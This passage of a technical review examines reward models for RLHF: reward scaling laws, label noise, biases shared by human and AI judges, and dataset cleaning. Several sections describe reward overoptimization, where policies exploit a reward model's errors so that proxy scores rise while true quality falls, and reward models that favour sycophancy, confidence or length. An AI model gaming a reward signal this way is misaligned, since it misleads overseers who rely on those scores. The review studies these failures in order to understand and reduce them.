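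The Qwen version of Skywork-Reward-V2 picked the more suitable of two answers 70.0% of the time, the highest rate among 24 model configurations, and the Llama version did so 68.0% of the time. But the Qwen version ranked the right answer first among all four only 49.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When Zhou and Li reworded a request without changing its meaning, the Qwen version kept the same ranking across all three wordings in 58% of cases. Models wrote all the requests and answers, so the test may not reflect how real users ask. Still, the results suggest that a curated dataset can teach a model which answer is generally better without teaching it to adapt to the person asking.

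Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found more specific faults in five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They gave the models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer of about 180 words and a correct answer that was either about as long or padded to nearly 480 words. An older model favored the padded answers, but several newer ones chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues connect this to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for length, and conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

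The models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the confident one higher. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by removing a single direction from a model's internal activations, which required little labeled data and no retraining. The same method didn't work well on sycophancy, the tendency to reward answers that agree with the user.

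Human guidance corrects only the faults that annotators notice, which is a weakness of the whole approach. If people and AI judges both prefer a confident tone, agreement between them won't reveal that preference.

### What has been released

Liu and colleagues released their eight reward models, which allowed other teams to test them. Their paper describes the license and attribution files that accompany the SynPref-40M dataset, but in its list of contributions they promise to release only the models. Readers asked on the paper's Hugging Face page whether the dataset would be released, and the page showed no reply as of May 2026.

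No other team appears to have reproduced the pipeline. Outside tests confirm that the models are strong, but the only evidence of how much of that strength comes from human guidance is from the team's own experiments. A full replication would be slow because each round depends on the labels and the reward model from the previous one. For this reason, Liu and colleagues compared most of the components over a single round.

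### What the human part costs

Fewer than 20 annotators did the human work, including some of the paper's authors, who were unpaid. Each pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which comes to 78,000 to 117,000 labels over 39 weeks.

The paper states elsewhere that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. This is consistent with the weekly figures, but they imply a total of roughly 100,000, so 500,000 is a loose upper limit. A total of 100,000 would be equivalent to 0.4% of the final 26 million pairs. The annotators' work would have cost between $10,000 and $70,000, not counting the authors' unpaid time or the cost of running the AI judges, which is much harder to estimate.

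The method is attractive because it needs few annotators, but that is also a risk. NVIDIA used more than 6,400 people for the 40,476 pairs of HelpSteer3, while fewer than 20 set the standard for a dataset over 600 times as large. If those few annotators shared a mistaken view of what makes a good answer, the judges and filters would have copied it across the dataset. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict guidelines make labels more consistent but may leave out minority preferences. They also avoided conflicting preferences because mixing them in early experiments led reward models to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format.

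For teams that want to copy the method, the paper gives two example plans for a $50,000 budget. It assumes $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples, and $0.01 for each pair in the final automatic stage. The first plan spends the whole budget on 100,000 human labels. The second splits it evenly between 50,000 human labels and 500,000 AI labels. The second plan also includes several million automatically filtered pairs, which the budget doesn't cover. Three million pairs would cost another $30,000.

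A plan within the budget could use 50,000 human labels ($25,000), 200,000 guided AI labels ($10,000) and 1.5 million automatically filtered pairs ($15,000). It is uncertain whether this would match the earlier 70-billion-parameter model, which is the example's goal. The 290,000 pairs that were enough in the experiment came from a process that used about 100,000 human labels, and the team did not test how much worse the filters become with half as many.

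### Choosing who labels each pair

A more direct way to combine people and models is routing, which means deciding whether a person or a model should label each pair. Ten pairs can be split in 1,024 ways, and each additional pair doubles that number, so no team could train a reward model on every split to find the best one.

*Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues (2024), replaces most of that training with prediction. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), the method predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then uses the predictions to choose a mixture. Miranda and colleagues tested the resulting reward models directly and in best-of-N selection, but left open whether the benefit carries over to policies trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. *Who Should We Listen to More?* also routes a limited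 number of pairs to people, but chooses them by how well the labels will represent different kinds of users.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the labels that need checking. A language model such as GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the team trains a reward model on these labels. They then calculate a score gap for each pair:

gap = r(answer labeled better) − r(answer labeled worse)

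A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned from the rest of the data. A gap near zero means the reward model scores the two answers about the same, and a negative gap means it scores the rejected answer higher. Xu and colleagues automatically reverse the labels with the most negative gaps and send the next most doubtful pairs to people.

The next reward model trains on the human labels and the AI labels with large gaps, but many of the doubtful pairs are left out. In most of the experiments, each human-labeled pair appeared four times in the training data so that the far more numerous AI labels would not outweigh it. The team then recalculates the gaps and repeats the process. When the team neither left out doubtful pairs nor repeated the human-labeled ones, five rounds of human labeling raised accuracy by only about one point.

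The method works because the same weights have to fit all the labels, so scattered errors stand out but a consistent error would not. If GPT-4o always labeled the longer answer as better, the reward model would learn that rule and the gaps would be large, so no person would see the pairs. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data, before the first round. Such a small sample can reveal a judge that has badly misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a subtler bias.

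They tested the method on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and on summaries of Reddit posts. The existing labels in each dataset served as the human labels, so the team didn't need to hire annotators. On the Anthropic data, GPT-4o's own labels were 74.7% accurate, and adding human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy to 89.6%. On the summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs improved accuracy only slightly, and repeating the process with no human labels barely improved it.

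The team then had the final reward model relabel each whole dataset and trained policies on the result with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with those of the starting model:

| Source of the labels | Anthropic data, win rate | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
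| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted labeling did two points better than using all the human labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that ordinary human labels contain mistakes, which their process filters out. The margin is small, though, and an LLM judged the comparisons.

The accuracies of nearly 90% are more puzzling because, by the earlier estimate, even a perfect reward model would match a single labeler's choices on Reddit summaries at most about 84% of the time. Probably either the test labels were more consistent than ordinary human labels or the pairs were easier. Real annotators disagree about a quarter of the time, so a small score gap may often mean that people are divided on a pair, and paying one more person to label it would do little to resolve the disagreement.

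## How much each further comparison adds

The simplest way to measure what further comparisons add is to test the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons, and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) also reports that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

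The gain per doubling depends on the dataset. Among the four that Shen and colleagues tested, a safety dataset gave the largest gains, between 2.4 and 4.7 points per doubling, and larger reward models gained less than small ones. No such rate can last, because disagreement among labelers limits the remaining gain to about a dozen points. Going from 64,000 pairs to 30 million takes about nine doublings, which at 1.1 points each would add almost 10 points.

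A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs also doesn't show how much a policy will improve when it is optimized for the model's scores, because optimization favors answers that the model overrates.

### Quality rises, then falls

Stiennon and colleagues saw this with human judges. They trained several policies against an early reward model, letting some move much further from the starting point than others, and had labelers compare the resulting summaries with those written by the Reddit users. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until higher scores from the reward model went with worse summaries.

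Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve by having a reference reward model with 6 billion parameters label the comparisons instead of people. They then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given 10 answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which the reference reward model scored at 0.48. Given 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but the reference reward model scored the tornado at −0.34. Given 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the reference reward model scored slightly higher than the sponge. The reference score jumps around like this on single questions, but its average over many questions rises smoothly and then falls as the number of answers grows.

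Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to each method of optimization:

true reward with best-of-N = d × (α − β × d)

true reward with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the true reward is the reference reward model's average score, set to 0 for the starting policy. α determines how fast the reward climbs at first, and β how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-N, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which best-of-N reaches with about 1,400 answers. Choosing among more answers would lower the true reward.

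The team chose the best-of-N formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fitted better than the alternatives they tried, but its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't hold for very small d.

Gao and colleagues connect α and β with two kinds of error. Random noise in the scores lowers α, because optimization then partly favors answers that scored well by luck. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, only half of any rise in the score is real, but quality still never falls. They attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's errors on answers unlike its training data, and these errors mostly affect β. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

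### More data without a clean law

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons, from under 2,000 to 90,000. More data gave a higher peak and less overoptimization. α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly in line with its logarithm, but they didn't follow as clean a rule as the amount of data changed.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. After one pass through 2,000 pairs, the average loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes through the same pairs lowered the loss to 0.684 but didn't raise the true reward. One pass through 8,000 distinct pairs lowered the loss to 0.655. Larger models didn't cross the 2,000-comparison threshold with much less data, although the team mentions other internal results that contradict this.

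The survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024) concludes from these experiments that, as a practical rule, doubling the data helps more than making the reward model four times larger. A 680-million-parameter model trained on 16,000 comparisons beat a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 8,000. But Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the model's size improved accuracy more than doubling the data did, so the trade-off evidently varies with the task or the measure.

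### The square root of a logarithm

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose a law for data size in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. For M comparisons and a divergence budget of K,

gain ≈ constant × √(min(ln M, K))

The gain is the rise in true reward over the starting policy, and the smaller of ln M and K limits it.

They prove this for a simplified setting with many possible answers. The answers' true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits any given prompt with probability p. Someone chooses M pairs to compare without knowing how good the answers are or which prompt will come. The policy then receives the labels and the prompt, and picks a suitable answer.

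The data limit the policy because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers. The labels give no information about any other answer, so the expected reward from picking one is only average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best suitable answer among those compared, and on average at most 2pM of those are suitable.

The best of n draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The chance that a draw is more than x standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), and the best of n draws is near the level that one draw in n exceeds, so setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/n gives x = √(2 ln n). The formula gives 3.0 for 100 draws and 4.3 for 10,000, a little above the exact averages of 2.5 and 3.9. By the same reasoning, the gain over the answers that the labels cover is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

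Raising the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by Δ, without changing its shape, produces a KL divergence of Δ²/(2σ²), the smallest possible for that increase. A KL budget of K therefore limits the gain to σ√(2K). This explains the early part of the best-of-N curve that Gao and colleagues measured, where the true reward rises with the square root of the divergence.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to these limits. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers uses about M comparisons and ranks the answers completely. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 answers. The policy draws about e^K of the suitable answers at random and picks the best, as in best-of-N. The guaranteed gain grows with √(ln √M). Because ln √M is half of ln M, this gain is below the upper limit only by a constant factor. The same law holds when the labels are noisy,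 but the constant then depends on the noise.

### From 600 pairs to 300,000

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter language model answer prompts from Chatbot Arena, about a third of them on coding, and used a 70-billion-parameter reference reward model to label pairs of its answers. They then trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. Each prompt contributed 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000.

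They then used each reward model to score 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average true reward that best-of-N reached at any N. They also tried tilting, an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty, which makes high-scoring answers more likely without always choosing the top one.

For each setting, the team fitted a + b × f(M) to ten reward models, trying four functions for f. The table gives R², the share of variation each fit explains, for some settings.

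| Reward model, labels and method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

These results rule out growth in line with M or √M, but they separate ln M from √(ln M) much less clearly. At 0.6 billion parameters, ln M fits about as well as √(ln M), and slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger models, statistical tests favored √(ln M) when the labels were exact. The two laws are hard to tell apart because ln M only doubles over this range, from 6.4 to 12.6, and a square root curve is nearly straight when its input doubles.

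The experiment supports the formula better than it supports the explanation behind it. The proof treats labels as useful only for choosing among answers that someone compared, but the experiment used new prompts and answers for testing, so the reward models had to generalize. The proof represents generalization only through the constant p. It also assumes that true rewards are normally distributed, and in the experiment they weren't. A reward model that generalizes well could in principle exceed the proof's limit, so the case for extending the law to 30 million pairs depends on experiments that stop at 300,000.

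### What a hundred times more data buys

If the law does hold that far, its predictions are easy to work out.

| Comparisons | ln M | √(ln M) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.40 | 2.53 |
| 300,000 | 12.61 | 3.55 |
| 30 million | 17.22 | 4.15 |

Going from 600 pairs to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 and adds 1.02 to √(ln M). Going from 300,000 to 30 million multiplies it by 100 and adds 0.60. Each gain in true reward is the fitted slope b times the increase in √(ln M), so the ratio of the two gains doesn't depend on b. The extra 29.7 million pairs would add a little under 60% of what the reward models gained between 600 pairs and 300,000.

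Plain ln M, scaled to match over the first step, would predict 0.76 for the second, so the choice between logarithmic laws changes the forecast by about a quarter. √M, scaled the same way, would predict 9.6, so ruling it out matters much more.

The second step would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 with AI labels, at the one to two cents per pair that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, and nearly $39 million with human labels at $1.30 per pair.

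The law applies to adding more pairs of the same kind, with labels from the same source. It can't predict the effect of better labels, such as those Liu and colleagues got by curating their 26 million pairs. It also comes from a dataset with 300 pairs for every prompt. Hou and colleagues found that new prompts help more than new answers to old ones, so 300,000 pairs spread over 300,000 prompts might give a larger gain than in the experiment.

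### Setting the divergence budget from the data

The smaller of ln M and K limits the gain, so the budget K should grow with ln M. A smaller budget keeps the policy from using all the information in the labels, and the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors when K is much larger.

A hundredfold increase in data raises ln M by 4.6, so the budget, K, could rise by up to 4.6. For best-of-N, K is roughly ln N − 1, so this would mean drawing 100 times as many answers. A more cautious developer could follow the guaranteed gain, which depends on √M, and raise the budget by 2.3, which would mean drawing 10 times as many.

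Aouad and colleagues didn't test this rule directly. They chose N for each reward model by finding where the true reward peaked, which developers can't do because they have no reference reward model. The law also doesn't include the constants needed to convert ln M into a budget. A developer could ask people once to compare the answers chosen at several values of N, set the budget from the results, and then raise it as the dataset grows.

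*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering errors in the reward model. It analyzes a softer version of best-of-N that favors high-scoring answers to an adjustable degree. If the reward model is perfect, always choosing the top answer is best. If it has errors, stronger selection raises both the possible reward and the damage from those errors, so an intermediate strength works best.

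A divergence budget that suits best-of-N won't suit reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further for a similar gain. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing divergence had no benefit beyond stopping training early, since policies trained with different penalties had about the same true reward at any given divergence. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

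### Choosing pairs during training

The proof assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance, and in the experiments one fixed model wrote all the answers. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive data collection, policy training and human preferences to future work. Other teams have tried the first two, though also with simulated preferences.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated a 9-billion-parameter policy and its reward model after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the current policy wrote 16 answers. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predicted the winner of each possible pair, and they requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The reward model would learn which classification is preferred from a label comparing "positive"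 with "Neutral.", but almost nothing from one comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched a policy trained on 200,000 pairs collected in advance. Updating the policy continuously and choosing informative pairs each contributed to the gain. A larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the final answers.

A tenfold saving in labels is valuable, but it corresponds to a modest improvement in the assistant. As the number of comparisons, M, grows from 20,000 to 200,000, √(ln M) rises only from 3.15 to 3.49. Where the curve is this flat, a small improvement in method has the same effect as collecting many times more data.

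The same team projects much larger savings. They fitted the policies' win rates over the starting policy with

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted to each method. Extending the two curves, they predict that a million labels collected their way would match a billion collected in advance. The second number is 5,000 times their largest dataset. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If training on pairs collected in advance leveled off at a lower win rate, no amount of such data would catch up.

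Repeating the whole process also helps. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the distance d into k rounds, with new labels and a new reward model for each, should add β × d × ln k to the final true reward, so each doubling of k would add the same amount.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models, collecting new preferences on 1,000 prompts each time. Overoptimization tended to shrink with each round, but for most versions of the method the gains diminished after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. This also enlarged the dataset each round, so some of the improvement may have come from its size.

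### How falling losses fit with slow gains

WorldPM's test loss fell as a power law over 15 million preference pairs. This can be true even if best-of-N gains grow only as √(ln M), because the loss averages over all pairs, while best-of-N depends on the few answers with the highest scores.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that, in the worst case, best-of-N falls short of the best policy by an amount that grows at least as fast as √(N × ε²), where ε² is the reward model's average squared error. Suppose that a hundred times more data cuts ε² to a tenth. N can then rise tenfold, perhaps from 1,000 to 10,000, before this shortfall is as large as before. But the best of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000, so a 90% cut in squared error makes the gain only 19% larger.

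In general, if ε² falls as M^(−c) for some constant c, then N can grow as M^c and K as c × ln M. The gain grows with √K, and therefore with √(ln M). A power law in the error thus leads to the slow growth in the gain that Aouad and colleagues observed.

This argument combines results from separate papers and has gaps. The shortfall is a worst case, and test loss differs from squared error and can improve without changing which answers the reward model prefers. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss lead to about the same true reward after optimization, whether the low loss comes from more data or a larger model. But they used at most 90,000 training pairs, far fewer than the millions over which WorldPM's losses fell.

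## What labeling errors do as the data grow

A dataset can grow a hundredfold while the share of wrong labels stays the same. Supporters of larger datasets are right that random errors cancel out, but errors that labelers share do not. Most real datasets contain both kinds.

### Random errors

Take a large group of similar pairs in which people slightly prefer one kind of answer, say the one with a worked example. Count each label for it as +1 and each label against it as −1, and let m be the average label without errors. If a random fraction e of the labels flips, the average becomes

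(1 − e) × m − e × m = (1 − 2e) × m

Single labels still scatter by about 1 around this average, so the average of n labels is uncertain by about 1/√n. Detecting the weakened preference as clearly as before therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which means each pair carries (1 − 2e)² times as much useful information. A flip rate of 10% requires about 1.6 times as many pairs, 25% requires 4 times as many, and 40% requires 25 times as many. At 50% the labels are random, so no number of them is enough.

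When 25% of labels are flipped, 300,000 pairs are worth about 75,000 clean ones. Under the square-root-of-log law, gains grow slowly with data, so these errors remove only about a fifth of what reward models gained between 600 and 300,000 pairs.

Real errors are also less damaging than uniform flips, because many of them fall on near ties. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler picks the lower-scoring answer 45% of the time when the scores differ by 0.2, but only 5% of the time when they differ by 3. A mistake on a close pair confuses two answers of almost equal quality, and disagreement among labels for such pairs helps the reward model learn that the gap is small. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that public preference datasets are noisy whatever the source of their labels, and notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous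 prompts.

The noisy-label experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* had errors of this kind. Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the exact ones. Uniform flips at that rate would require about nine times as many pairs. The growth still followed √(ln M), with a slightly looser fit. This result tests the shape of the curve but provides little evidence of how much the noise reduced reward at a given size.

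### A bias that labelers share

The table shows how often a majority vote picks the right answer in two cases. In the first, 70% of people prefer answer A, but a quarter of the labels flip at random, so only 60% of labels favor A. In the second, 60% of people would prefer the shorter answer on its merits, but the labelers are all biased toward longer answers, so only 40% of labels favor the shorter one.

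| Labels | Random flips | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

More labels help in the first case but make the second worse. In Bradley–Terry scores, the biased labels put the longer answer ahead by 0.41. After 100 labels, that estimate is uncertain by about 0.20, so the lead could still be due to chance. After 10,000, the uncertainty is 0.02, which is too small for chance to explain the lead.

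Almost every pair contains a longer and a shorter answer, so a million pairs on a million subjects give the reward model nearly a million labels about length. It gets far fewer about any single subject, and no developer collects 10,000 labels on one pair.

The WorldPM reward models relied less on length as the number of forum votes grew, but that was possible because the voters had often preferred a shorter reply. If the voters had overrated length, the models would have learned to do the same from more votes.

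### Measured biases in people

People are easily swayed by things other than quality. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that fake references and rich formatting influence human judges as well as language models. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment on the effect of position, in which shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason.

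In Wu's own experiment on the reasons people give for their choices, 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. In four trials, they were then shown the answer they had rejected, presented as their choice, and had to explain why they chose it. They did not object in 91% of these trials. One participant, who had compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. NVIDIA's annotators also had to justify their choices in writing, but this result suggests that a fluent justification is weak evidence of a settled preference.

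### Measured biases in AI judges

One way to measure a judge's position bias is to show it the same answer twice, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) does. Any preference must then come from the order. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, instead had twelve language models judge 2,205 pairs of different answers in seven languages, once in each order. These are four of the twelve:

| Judge | Chose the first answer in both orders | Chose the second answer in both orders | Same verdict in both orders |
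|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |

The stronger judges have little position bias left, and newer models may have even less, but length bias is more persistent. On average, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while the human annotators chose it in 60.2%. When the two answers were similar in length, judges and people barely differed on overall quality. When one answer was at least twice as long, the judges favored it 9.1 points more often than people did. Longer answers also tend to contain more, so length alone may not explain the difference.

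Most judges also favored answers from their own model family. In nine of the twelve combinations that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, a judge preferred these answers by 5 to 11 points more than expected from the comparison with people and other judges. GPT-5 had the largest such preference, for answers by GPT-4, but Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavored its own answers.

AI judges make the same mistakes as one another, which is the most worrying finding for large AI-labeled datasets. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with people (Cohen's kappa of 0.46 versus 0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed, usually because the annotator had called a tie. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge. Only one person labeled each pair, so some of these errors may be the annotator's, but that wouldn't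 explain why the judges agree so much with each other.

### From a slight skew to a strong preference

A reward model can be more biased than its training labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattery. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the team compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs.

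The reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of the pairs. They differed most for jargon and vagueness, on more than half of the pairs. The reward models scored the answer with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but people preferred lists about as often, so this is a bias only if people's preference for lists is itself a mistake.

The team then looked for the cause in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer used jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the time. On average across all five features, having more of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with being chosen by the reward models and −0.12 with being chosen by people. The paper describes the training labels as human, although models had labeled most of the collection. Either way, a faint pattern in the labels became a strong one in the scores. Fein and colleagues found that reward models have a similar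 bias toward a confident tone.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and retrained reward models of several sizes. The models kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy on held-out pairs, and the team concluded that the datasets were very tolerant of noise.

That measure flatters the models, because guessing already scores 50%. A reward model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy, but it has lost 7 of the 20 points that separated it from a coin. Still, the loss is small for so many wrong labels, and the arithmetic of random errors explains why. If the true chance that A wins is p, flips change the chance in the data to

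e + (1 − 2e) × p

If 30% of labels are flipped at random, an answer that should be preferred 80% of the time is labeled the winner 62% of the time. It still wins more often than not, so accuracy, which only measures whether the model picks the right winner, need not fall. Shen and colleagues saw predicted probabilities bunch around 0.5 in this way.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels, 75.7% when half the labels were random (so roughly a quarter were wrong), and 53.2% when all of them were random.

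Wu swapped labels in Anthropic's set of 160,800 pairs and measured the accuracy and score gaps of two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, which few developers would notice. But the average score gap between the better and worse answer halved at 16% swapped labels for the small model and at 33% for the large one. The formula above predicts about 25% when gaps are small, which is between the two measurements.

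The swaps also made the smaller reward model rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Random errors reduce the useful information in the data, and length is one of the few things a model can learn from very little information. Random errors can therefore strengthen a bias that nobody put in the labels.

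Wu tested how this affects an assistant's answers by using each damaged reward model to pick the best of N answers, with N up to 64, and scoring the picks with the undamaged model. The benefit of picking this way shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%. But every damaged model's own scores kept rising with N, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

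The effect of labeling errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps in one test and the 30% with the largest in another. Reversing the clear pairs left most of the signal intact, while reversing the close ones nearly destroyed it. In the small model, the choice between two test answers changed on 23% of pairs when the clear pairs were reversed and on 40% when the close ones were. This is consistent with the claim that errors on near ties do little harm, because ordinary noise leaves about half the near ties labeled correctly, whereas here every one was wrong. A labeler with a consistent quirk on close calls, such as always taking the longer answer, would do similar damage.

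Large errors can go unnoticed in practice too. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that changed the preferred answer in nearly half of its examples. People found it months after the release by reading the data.

### Removing doubtful pairs

The opposite experiment is to clean a dataset and see whether the policy improves. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO each time. Some methods asked GPT-4o to check the labels, and others let six public reward models vote. A separate reward model then scored the policies' answers:

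| Cleaning method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs if most reward models disagree | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those pairs instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reverse those pairs instead | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing pairs by vote worked best on all four datasets. The reward model used for scoring may favor the same responses as the voters, but GPT-4o also rated the policies trained with the cleaned data at least as good as those trained with the uncleaned data in 65% to 77% of comparisons.

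Reversing labels usually did worse than removing the pairs. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had marked and found many bad prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to write product descriptions without any product data. Neither label is right for such a pair, so reversing the label doesn't fix it. Liu and colleagues gained from reversing labels in Skywork-Reward-V2, but their filter was unusually accurate.

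It is less clear how many pairs to remove. Yeh and Li put the best share at 20% to 30%. But for UltraFeedback, removing the pairs with the smallest score gaps lowered the average reward at every share from 10% to 40%.

Voting helped here, though it didn't in the PRIMEAPE result. It removes the errors that judges make separately and keeps the ones they share. Yeh and Li also used the vote only to discard weak pairs. When both answers were harmful, GPT-4o had to pick one and kept about half of such pairs, while the six reward models tended to split, which made the pair more likely to be discarded.

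### More votes, random order and corrected losses

Paying several people to label the same pair lowers the error rate, but spending the money on labels for new pairs is more efficient. If single labels are wrong 25% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 15.6% of the time. By the (1 − 2e)² rule, a pair labeled by three people is worth 0.47 of a correctly labeled pair, while three different pairs with one label each are worth 0.75. This supports the decision by Stiennon and colleagues to label most pairs once. Repeated labels make more sense for test sets, or where writing the answers costs more than judging them.

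If a judge tends to choose the first answer, shuffling the order of the answers turns this position bias into random noise, which more data can overcome. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that random swapping turns errors that favor one side into errors that are equally likely in both directions. Shuffling doesn't fix length bias, because the longer answer is still longer in either position.

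Another remedy is to change the loss. *Robust DPO*, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, assumes that a known fraction e of labels is wrong and uses

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss with the given label − e × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss that clean labels would have given. With e = 0.1 and the losses of 0.37 and 1.17 from the first worked example, it is 0.27. The correction removes the pull toward 0.5, but it can't restore lost information. Dividing by 1 − 2e magnifies the random scatter, and the formula is undefined at e = 0.5. It also treats every pair as equally likely to be mislabeled. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) drops that assumption and estimates the chance of a flip from the content of each pair.

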